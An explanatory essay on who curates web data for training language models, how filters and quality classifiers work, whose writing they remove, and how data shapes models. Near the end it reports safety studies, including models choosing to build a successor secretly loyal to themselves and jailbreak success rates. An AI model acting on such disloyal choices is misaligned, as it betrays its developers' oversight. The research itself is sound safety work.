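# Private curators of AI training data: their legitimacy and accountability

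## How a training corpus is made and who makes it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next in a very large body of existing text, called its training corpus. Programs that produce images learn from a corpus of pictures and captions. Most of a text corpus comes from the public web, so somebody has to collect the pages, throw out the unwanted ones and decide how much of the rest to use. Practitioners call this work curation. A curator is any person or body that decides what enters, stays in or leaves a corpus, or how people label its contents.

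Nearly all curators work outside government, in companies, nonprofits, research groups and volunteer communities, or sometimes as lone programmers. Nobody elected them, and most of the people whose writing fills the corpus have never heard of them. This raises questions of legitimacy (whether a curator has the standing to decide for others) and accountability (whether anyone can make a curator explain its decisions and face consequences for them). Both questions depend on what curators decide, which is easiest to see in how they handle a single page.

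### From web page to corpus

Suppose a village beekeeping club puts up a web page, in English, on treating hives for mites, with some advice and a long table of doses. The fullest public record of what happens to such a page is *Olmo 3* (2025), in which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, describes how it made its own language models. Other curators follow much the same stages in a different order.

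A training corpus starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit founded in 2007, has the largest free collection of these copies. According to its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), its crawler gathered 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (roughly, websites) between 6 and 19 November 2026, and 767.9 million of the addresses were new to the archive. The beekeepers can keep the crawler out with robots.txt, a small file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may not visit. Otherwise, Common Crawl decides whether to include their site, mostly by a formula that favours well-linked sites, and it takes only a sample of pages from each site. It makes almost no judgement about content. Its director told Baack that classifying the material was "up to the downstream user" (*A Critical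 Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, 2024).

The crawler saves a page's underlying code, including menus, advertisements and footers. A second program, the extractor, then has to find the main text. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, rejects it because it contains remnants of menus. The choice of extractor affects how much text comes out. In a trial on 10,000 archive files in *FLUX* (2026), two extractors each yielded about 279 billion tokens, the short chunks of text used to measure a corpus. A third, Trafilatura, ran much more slowly and yielded fewer, though this may mean only that it let through less rubbish, and the Turkish team uses it. The maintainers of each dataset choose the extractor, usually from free tools that other people wrote, and their choice may determine whether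 a beekeepers' table of doses, for example, ends up in the corpus.

Next, a language detector estimates what language the page is in and gives a confidence score. The Allen Institute keeps only pages with English text. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English corpus of two trillion tokens, built by the Chinese company Meituan from pages that scored above 0.5 for English. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on Portuguese models, adds a second detector and sets the threshold at 0.87. *CORTEX* (2026), on a corpus that covers Chinese and English, also gives text in the wrong language a lower score at the later quality stage. The maintainers choose the threshold, but all four projects use an existing detector, fastText, a free tool from researchers at Facebook.

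Curators then apply filters, which are rules or models that keep some documents and remove others. A blocklist removes documents that come from listed websites or contain listed words. The Allen Institute uses one against spam and adult sites, and Li and colleagues combined public lists with their own. Mechanical rules then drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Many curators take these rules from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, or from C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl that Google released.

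Small changes to such rules can add or remove billions of documents. Li and colleagues calculated that the customary rules would have left them 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while their relaxed version left 34.2 billion. The customary rules remove pages of fifty words or fewer and pages on which less than 80 percent of the characters are letters. Li and colleagues lowered these limits to 25 words and 26 percent because the old ones were deleting mathematics. A beekeeping page that consists mostly of doses could fail the customary rules and pass the relaxed ones. The comparison measures only how much text stays, not whether it was worth keeping. A model-based filter later removed 11 billion of the documents that the relaxed rules had let through.

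Removing duplicates is mostly routine work. Successive crawls collect the same page, and other sites copy it. The Allen Institute deletes exact copies, then near copies, then long passages that recur across documents. From each group of near copies, it keeps the one that the crawler saved last. If a national association has reposted the club's advice under its own name, the association's version may be kept instead of the club's.

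The quality classifier involves more judgement than any earlier stage. It is a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble examples someone has called good, so whoever picks the examples decides what counts as good. *Olmo 3* used answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, along with collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, as its good examples, and ordinary web text as the contrast. Documents that read like helpful answers therefore tend to score higher.

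In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) built their scorer differently. They started with 511 English documents and a 0-to-5 scale of educational value, both from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset from the company Hugging Face. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in computer science, English studies, physics and mathematics scored the documents, three people to each, and a majority agreed on 78.5 percent of them. The team then identified the three large language models whose scores were closest to the annotators', used them to score up to 500,000 documents in each of 35 languages, and trained a small, fast model to reproduce those scores. The human input to this process was the fifteen annotators' scores and a set of instructions that another organisation wrote. Li and colleagues trained their small model on 500,000 documents that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had scored,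 with no human panel for the labels.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" narrowly, as predicted usefulness for training, which is only a proxy for how a model later performs on standard tests. Quality in this sense does not measure whether the mite treatment works.

Finally, the maintainers mix the web text with sources they have chosen by name. The Allen Institute's mix is 76.1 percent web pages, 13.6 percent academic PDFs and 6.9 percent computer code. The rest is mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Its researchers chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures, testing each one, and fitting equations that predict test results from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, within a limit on how often any material could repeat. The developer's choice of tests therefore determines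 how much text on each subject the model is trained on. Web text fell from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the mix, while code tripled through repetition, from 137 billion to 409 billion.

The Allen Institute's counts for the web portion run as follows.

| Point in the process | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Start: 104 Common Crawl archives | 252.6 billion |
| After blocklist, rules and English-only filter | 38.8 billion |
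| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About 1.2 percent of the documents reach the model. This overstates the loss of distinct writing, because many documents in the archives are copies. Li and colleagues removed exact copies first and found only 41.4 billion different documents among 184.9 billion.

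### From corpus to finished model

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict this corpus. The Allen Institute follows it with a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, which combine the best of the earlier text with mathematics problems, code and sample instructions. Post-training then uses less data, chosen more deliberately, to shape how the model behaves with users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one common method in its notice on model training. The model writes several answers to the same request, and human reviewers rate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Further training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

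By this point, training has blended the club's page with everything else the model has learned about how people write about bees. Annotators now judge whether an answer about mites is good. They normally apply guidelines, which are written instructions from the developer, or a firm working for it, on which answers to prefer.

Some annotators also write the standard for a good answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows a former journalist who took work through Mercor, an American supplier of training data. Several hundred people on the project invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. The managers called the customer "the client" and never told the former journalist whose model the work was for.

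### The curators

Common Crawl supplies an archive that several organizations turn into training data. LAION, a German nonprofit, extracted image links and captions from it and published them as datasets for image models. EleutherAI, a research group started by online volunteers, made The Pile, a widely used text corpus. Baack describes how its web portion was filtered by a classifier that favored text similar to pages Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, which they limited to openly licensed and public-domain text. Hugging Face runs the site where much of the field exchanges models and data, and it maintains the FineWeb family of corpora. Common Crawl reports that Hugging Face has also hosted parts of the Common Crawl archive since April 2026, alongside the copy at Amazon. The Allen Institute publishes its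 corpora under the name Dolma.

Other curators make word lists, scoring tools or ratings instead of corpora, and their judgements enter a corpus when a dataset maintainer adopts them. Google used the crowdsourced "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" to remove pages from C4. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective, a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists to rate the reliability of news sites and sells the ratings. People who make tools like these may have designed them for comment sections or advertising rather than for AI training.

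Annotation firms hire people to write, rate or label examples for AI developers. According to 茄子's article on Mercor's finances, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), Scale AI has long served OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and Surge AI specialises in ratings and expert preferences. The article puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. The work now extends to more highly paid professionals. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). One firm can serve many competing developers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that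 it is now seeking Chinese developers too.

The large AI developers are also non-state actors that curate data on a vast scale, but they sell products under names the public knows, so dissatisfied users can complain to them or stop buying. Most AI law also applies to them. According to a notice from the European Union's AI Office, the AI Act requires "all providers of general-purpose AI models" to publish a summary of their training content, and California's disclosure law also applies to developers of generative AI. A nonprofit that publishes a corpus but no model has no such duty under either law, though copyright and privacy law still apply to it. The distinction between developers and other curators is not always clear. The Allen Institute builds both corpora and models, and annotation firms are businesses with customers, though those customers are developers rather than the public.

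### How much rests on shared sources

Common Crawl (2024) estimated that its archive supplies 70–90 percent of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. It gave no method for the estimate, which it made in a submission to the British government arguing for a copyright exception that would cover its own work. Still, the estimate is consistent with the figures for models whose makers publish the details. More than 80 percent of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl, according to Baack. For *Olmo 3* the share is 76.1 percent, or nearly 79 percent including the mathematical web pages that another team had already extracted from the same archive.

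The Turkish, Portuguese and Meituan projects all still start from Common Crawl, as do *FLUX* and *CORTEX*. One reason is that running a crawler is expensive. Another is that using the same source makes models easier to compare. BigScience, an international research project of 2021–2022, included a filtered version of Common Crawl partly because leaving it out would have made its model hard to compare with earlier ones. Builders often start with pages that others have already filtered. *MoganBert-TR* begins with the Turkish part of FineWeb2, which Hugging Face had already filtered, and runs a further Turkish filter over it.

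All of this evidence comes from developers who disclose what they do, and they are not the ones with the most users. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, as Baack noted. Anthropic lists its sources as its crawler ClaudeBot, material from users, data it generates itself and third-party datasets, some of them openly available, but it does not name the datasets. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI find and choose pages, and that OpenAI's disclosure under the California law gives little more than broad categories such as publicly available internet sources and licensed datasets.

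So nobody outside these companies can check the 70–90 percent figure for the models that most people use. The claim about "nearly all" models is also based on the number of models, not users. Hundreds of small academic models built on Common Crawl could make it true even if the few dominant products drew mainly on private crawls. Companies with their own crawlers could equally be using the archive to fill gaps, since a crawler that began work in 2023 cannot fetch a page that disappeared in 2015. Outsiders also cannot tell whether these developers use the public blocklists, language detectors and quality scorers. If they do, upstream curators' decisions affect their models even if none of the pages came from Common Crawl.

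## When a filter expresses a value judgement

In curation, a value judgement is a choice that technical facts alone do not settle and that favours some people's speech or interests over others'. A curator makes one by deleting a beekeeping club's page for reading too little like Wikipedia, and the club might well complain. Much the same kind of program can delete a page of garbled characters, which gives nobody reason to complain.

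The rules used to filter Google's C4 corpus combine value judgements with other kinds of decision. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), C4's makers removed pages containing "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use to fill an empty layout. This was a purely technical choice, because dummy text isn't meant to say anything. Their use of the crowdsourced list of obscenities was a value judgement, because no measurement can show whether frank writing about sex belongs in a corpus, and excluding it removes more of some people's writing than others'. They also dropped any page that a language detector did not rate as at least 99 percent likely to be English. If the detector rejects a page that is in English, that is a mistake by the makers' own standard.

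A filter's mistakes can affect some groups more than others, just as its value judgements can. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested four language detectors on websites that were mostly in English. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to reject a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the paragraphs that the detectors marked as foreign were in English but full of local names for people, places and products. Others were in another language, because the site gave its text in, say, both English and Chinese. Misreading a name is a mistake, but dropping a bilingual page is closer to a judgement, since somebody has to decide whether it counts as English. A mistake also becomes a judgement once curators know about it and decide that the lost pages are not worth the effort of fixing it.

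### How a quality classifier works

OpenAI described the quality classifier for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and other curators copied the design. As positive examples, its researchers gathered documents they took to be good: Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages popular on Reddit. For negative examples they used unfiltered Common Crawl. These were ordinary web pages, some of them good, and nobody had judged them to be bad. A statistical program learned which words are more common in one set than in the other and used them to give every page a score between 0 and 1.

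Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what such a score means when the classifier is perfect and has seen equal amounts of both sets. Let G be the probability of a document among the positive examples, and W its probability on the ordinary web. Then:

score = G / (G + W)

A document scores 0.9 if it is nine times as likely to appear among the positive examples as on the ordinary web. The score reflects truth, usefulness or good writing only so far as these go together with likeness to the examples. It also rises when a document is unlike the rest of the web. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on text filtered in this way, and stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. With most sets of positive examples, however, the strictest filters did not produce the models that were best at predicting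 those examples. The researchers conclude that "quality" in this sense is closer to similarity of style or subject.

The last step is a rule that turns scores into decisions. The simplest rule discards every page that scores below a threshold. OpenAI instead drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. The numbers came from a distribution in which large values are rare, and a setting called alpha controls how rare. The chance of keeping a page was therefore 1 / (2 − score)^alpha. OpenAI set alpha to 9, so it always kept a page that scored 1. The chance fell to 42 percent for a score of 0.9, less than 3 percent for 0.5, and 1 in 512 for 0.

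EleutherAI used the same lottery for the Pile but set alpha to 3, which gives a page that scores 0 a one-in-eight chance of being kept. *The Pile* (2021) explains that the researchers chose 3 because it kept as much text as they needed, about 24 percent of the original pages. An alpha of 1 would have kept 59 percent, and an alpha of 9 would have kept 6 percent.

Tests can show whether a classifier tells its two sets of examples apart and how much text a given threshold leaves, but deciding whether Wikipedia and links popular on Reddit are the right models of good writing takes a value judgement. This is why Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, say that quality filtering "necessarily implies a value judgment".

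Lucy and colleagues tested the effect of the choice of positive examples by training several versions of the GPT-3 classifier that differed only in those examples. They then looked at which pages each version scored in the top tenth. If subject made no difference, 10 percent of the pages on every subject would be in that top tenth. With pages linked from Reddit as the positive examples, the figure was 32 percent for news and media and 20 percent for software and data. With Wikipedia as the positive examples, research and universities came first at 26 percent, just ahead of film. The Reddit version put 43 percent of game developers' pages in the top tenth, and the Wikipedia version put a third of sopranos' pages there.

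### Whose pages the early filters removed

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it rated highest. They ran it on 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all roughly the same kind of writing, and each can be linked through the school's postcode to census data on its neighbourhood.

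Across the 968 schools with good enough records, average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. These effects were small. The average score was only one percentage point higher where local home values were double, where a school had four times as many students, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Together, all the factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject made a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than those about food, while writing as "I" or addressing the reader as "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The comparison of schools did not adjust for subject, so part of the gap may come from what students in richer places choose to write about.

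Gururangan and colleagues found that the filter's scores did not match other standards of quality, which weakens the defence that it measures something everyone values and that well-funded schools simply produce more of it. Scores did not differ between 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. For 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign learners, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored lower than fan fiction.

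Lucy and colleagues extended the question from schools to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They used what the owners wrote there to work out each site's subject, its country, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and the person's occupation. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under the copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 23 percent of estate agents' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower under all five quality filters that rely on a trained model, though the relationship was weak.

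Other results fit less well with the idea that filters favour the powerful. Individuals' pages survived more often than organisations', and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores. The subject of a site usually mattered more than who ran it or where. The study leaves out sites without an "about" page and tests each filter separately, whereas curators use several in a row.

That last point matters because losses compound. For example, a collection might have 1,000,000 pages, 5 percent of them from one group, and a filter might remove 40 percent of that group's pages and 10 percent of everyone else's.

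| | The group's pages | Other pages | The group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5% |
| Removed | 20,000 | 95,000 | |
| After the filter | 30,000 | 855,000 | 3.4% |

The group loses 40 percent of its pages, but its share falls by only about a third because the whole collection shrinks too. After two more filters with the same removal rates, the group would have 10,800 of the remaining 703,350 pages, or 1.5 percent.

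### African American Language

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for losses of this kind in African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. The study ran an automatic dialect classifier over 12 public corpora. It labelled 0.18 percent of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, a corpus with relatively little filtering, but only 0.007 percent in the original RedPajama. The clearest comparison is between Hugging Face's FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only the FineWeb pages that a classifier rates as educational. The share was about 0.03 percent in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth as much.

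The team then tested 16 filters, including language detectors, toxicity scorers, quality classifiers and large language models that rate documents. Each filter scored equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and in what the study calls White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower scores on average to the documents in African American Language.

The dialect classifier is the weak point of this evidence. Three annotators who speak African American Language checked a sample of the documents it had picked out from C4. Even among those classified with the highest confidence, they found features of the variety in only 23 percent. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a curator might reasonably want to drop. If RedPajama-v2, the dataset used to test the 16 filters, contains similar lists, some of the low scores are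 due to junk text. The African American documents were also about a third shorter on average, and both of the earlier studies found that longer documents tend to score higher. The result is therefore better evidence that most filters lean in one direction than of how far they lean. Keeping more text with features of the variety would not always be an improvement either, because the annotators judged about half of such texts in C4 unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the variety in advertisements.

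### Scores for educational value

The filters in the two older studies date from 2020 to 2023. A review from May 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still cites both studies as evidence of whom quality filters exclude. But many curators now write down a standard and have a large language model apply it, instead of collecting examples of good writing.

Much of this work follows the example of FineWeb-Edu. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that its makers had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages on their 0-to-5 scale. They instructed it to focus on grade-school and middle-school teaching so that it would not favour highly technical pages, such as summaries of scientific papers. They then used a small model for the rest of the scoring. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with a large commercial model would cost about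 $46 million. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

A written standard is easier to criticise than a set of examples. Critics had to infer the GPT-3 filter's standard from its results, whereas anyone can read the FineWeb-Edu instructions and object that a corpus for adults should not favour lessons for children. Under those instructions, the beekeepers' advice on mites might score well and their report on the honey show badly. FineWeb-Edu's makers reported that the filter increased the share of pages about education, history and politics, and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. They also reported that a model trained on the unfiltered version was better at predicting African American tweets.

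Later projects have reused the standard in many languages. Ali and colleagues, who adopted it for their 35-language scorer, report that some annotators in a pilot partly misunderstood the instructions until they were trained, and that even trained annotators disagreed widely about a few documents whose value was "highly subjective". *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adds only information about the language to the original instructions. Projects also set different thresholds. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) counts a score of 2 as high quality for its Arabic corpus, while *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) requires 3.5.

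These scorers make mistakes as well as expressing judgements. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Average scores rose under all three classifiers tested, and between 5 and 7 percent of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance at a threshold of 3. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the average rose in all 26 subject areas. Some of the rewritten pages may have become clearer and so better for teaching. But human raters who applied the same instructions to 100 pages gave scores 0.77 points lower than the language model did, which suggests that the model's scores are too high. Those pages were chosen because rewriting made a large difference to them, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. If layout and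 tone change a page's score for educational value, the classifier is failing by its makers' own standard. When it scores school lessons above film reviews, it is doing what its makers intended.

The best argument for these filters is that they improve models' test results. FineWeb-Edu raised a test model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, from 33 to 37 percent, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. Its makers chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning and tests of other abilities. That is a good reason, but it does not make the choice purely technical, since somebody had to pick the tests and decide how to weigh them. Deas and colleagues point out that standard tests are unlikely to contain any African American Language. A curator who looks only at such tests could delete nearly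 all of it from the training data and see no drop in the scores.

### If every filter must prefer something

A curator might reply that saying a filter expresses values is hardly an objection, because every option does. A filter keeps some pages and drops others, so it always favours somebody, and not filtering at all would favour whoever produces the most spam.

Some selection is inevitable, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge, but curators can still be expected to give reasons for it. The paper also accepts that the standards it compared the filter with have biases of their own. By 2016, for instance, 84 percent of Pulitzer Prizes had gone to white authors. Judges have to find for one side or the other, and they are still expected to give reasons. Curators can likewise say what they chose, explain why, and show what the alternatives would have done. Gururangan and colleagues ask for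 roughly this, and they would accept a reason as modest as "this text was available" or "this version did better on our tests".

OpenAI met part of that standard. It published its positive examples and its sampling formula, which allowed outsiders to rebuild the filter. It also reported that filtering improved its model's predictions on several other kinds of text. It did not explain why WebText should stand for good writing. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) went further. It found that language models scored "text quality" inconsistently because the idea is ambiguous. Partly to get better labels, it made the standard explicit, with separate scorers for educational value, for science and technology, and for toxic content.

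Once curators state a reason for using a filter, others can check it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that a quality classifier trained with pages linked from Reddit as positive examples kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69.3 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. This result conflicts with the common assumption that a quality filter will also remove harmful text, and a curator who had defended this filter on grounds of safety would need another reason for using it.

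Curators can also compare filters before choosing one. Three of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested did not score African American Language lower, so filtering need not have this effect. People can also review individual removals. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to consider what harm might come from keeping or removing each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that toxicity filters and word lists had flagged. Two students don't represent the public, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed. But the task made the students consider the harm of removal, which a toxicity score does not measure.

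Measuring the effect on a particular group need not take much work either. In the imaginary collection above, a random sample of 10,000 pages would include about 500 from the group, enough to distinguish a removal rate of 40 percent from one of 10 percent. Identifying those pages is harder. Lucy and colleagues did not try to identify race or gender, because few people state them on an "about" page and guesses could be wrong. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographic details at scale would itself be a form of surveillance. Curators can therefore publish their standards and reasons with little effort, but to report whose writing they removed, they may need information that the writers never agreed to give.

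## How far curation shapes the finished model

A curator's legitimacy matters mainly if its choices affect how models behave. If a model turned out the same whichever pages a filter removed, the beekeeping club might still feel slighted, but the curator would have little power to justify.

The most reliable way to measure this influence is to train two models that differ only in their data, but this is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. Researchers therefore use small models, mostly with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest commercial models are many times bigger.

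In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually large set of these comparisons, training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on altered versions of C4 and the Pile. Removing the 9 percent of C4 that a quality classifier rated lowest improved question answering by 2.5 percent on average, although answers about books got worse. They also used Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring tool, to remove toxic pages. The model trained with the strictest setting, which cut 39 percent of the text, wrote less toxic text but was worse at recognising toxicity, and its question answering fell by 2.7 percent.

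The same team tested the effect of the data's age by pretraining models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and tested it on material from different years. Scores fell by 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test material, and by 2.8 points for each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test material. The age of the fine-tuning examples mattered about seven times as much, but fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test did not cancel the effect of old pretraining text.

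### What a model knows

Curators most clearly influence a model's knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford on removing hazardous biological knowledge. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on the subject. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of test about the missing subject, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

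The gap also persisted through further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as it took to defeat safeguards added after pretraining. However, filtering did not stop a model from using a passage on the subject supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues made this gap on purpose, but a careless filter could make one just as durable. Their blocklist was deliberately broad, and a classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged in the data for the final stage of training. General test scores did not reveal that anything was missing.

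Experiments that remove whole sources show a similar pattern. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) reports that excluding websites that had opted out of crawling by January 2025 barely affected the general knowledge of 1.5-billion-parameter models, but that excluding major publishers lowered performance in biomedicine. When Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia from the Pile, average question-answering performance fell by only 0.3 percent. Removing PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, lowered the average by 1.2 percent and performance on biomedical questions by 5.8 percent. Removing Common Crawl, which made up over a quarter of the text, caused the largest average drop, 4.8 percent.

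A source affects a model most when few others cover the same topic. One club's page on mites makes no measurable difference if a hundred other clubs publish the same advice. A filter that removed all of those pages could leave a gap in the model's knowledge that standard tests would miss.

### Whose language it handles well

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) gives an example of the same pattern in language. Its researchers continued a model's pretraining on Québec French, leaving out one source at a time and repeating the others to keep the amount of text constant. Without a collection of literary texts, the model's score on regional expressions fell from 33.7 to 28.3 percent. Leaving out Wikipedia, which was twice as large, made no difference. Grammar scores moved by less than a point whichever source was left out.

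Quality scorers also affect the finished model. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy differed by about 6 percent between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring text in a language. The scorers themselves depend on rather arbitrary choices. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), training the scorer on a different random sample of "good" documents changed the final model's results more than the ordinary randomness of training. The paper suggests that this choice can matter especially in languages with little text.

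The evidence on dialects is weaker. In a controlled comparison of a real filter, training on FineWeb-Edu made models worse at predicting African American tweets, but how well a model predicts tweets is only a rough guide to how well it serves the people who write them.

### The attitudes it expresses

Tice and colleagues asked whether models behave worse because so much of the web describes AI behaving badly. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. For one version, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of intelligent machines. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

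The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model could build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one secretly loyal to the model's own. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios matched by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
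| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad portrayals added | 51% | 40% |
| Good portrayals added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test because no invented documents covered those scenarios. In both columns, adding good examples did more than removing bad ones. But the researchers trained each version only once, and picking one of two written options is weak evidence of how a model would act in a real task.

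In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also did much more than filter. They rewrote harmful pages as educational ones, added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and tagged unsafe passages so that the model could learn to avoid them. For their 1.7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, a drop that cannot be attributed to filtering alone. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can infer unsafe behaviour from entirely safe text, which would limit what any filter could achieve.

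Training data also affects the political slant of a model's answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. They used three kinds of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. They then applied standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects, so additional training on Chinese does not fully explain the result. But articles concentrated late in training may have more effect than the same articles scattered through trillions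 of tokens.

For ordinary corpora, the evidence that training data shapes a model's politics is correlational. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the data behind three open model families. Documents they classified as left-leaning outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining corpora, and by 4.5 and 6.3 to one in two post-training sets. They also compared the balance of opinion in each dataset with the answers of the model trained on it, across eight policy issues such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

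Eight issues is a small sample, and the pretraining corpora agree with one another even more closely, at 0.96, so a model's views would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. The agreement between corpora also suggests that curators have little effect on a model's general political direction. Their makers filtered the corpora differently, but the differences went with stronger or weaker stances on some issues and almost never with opposite ones. The political lean seems to come mostly from what people publish on the web.

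### The case for limited influence

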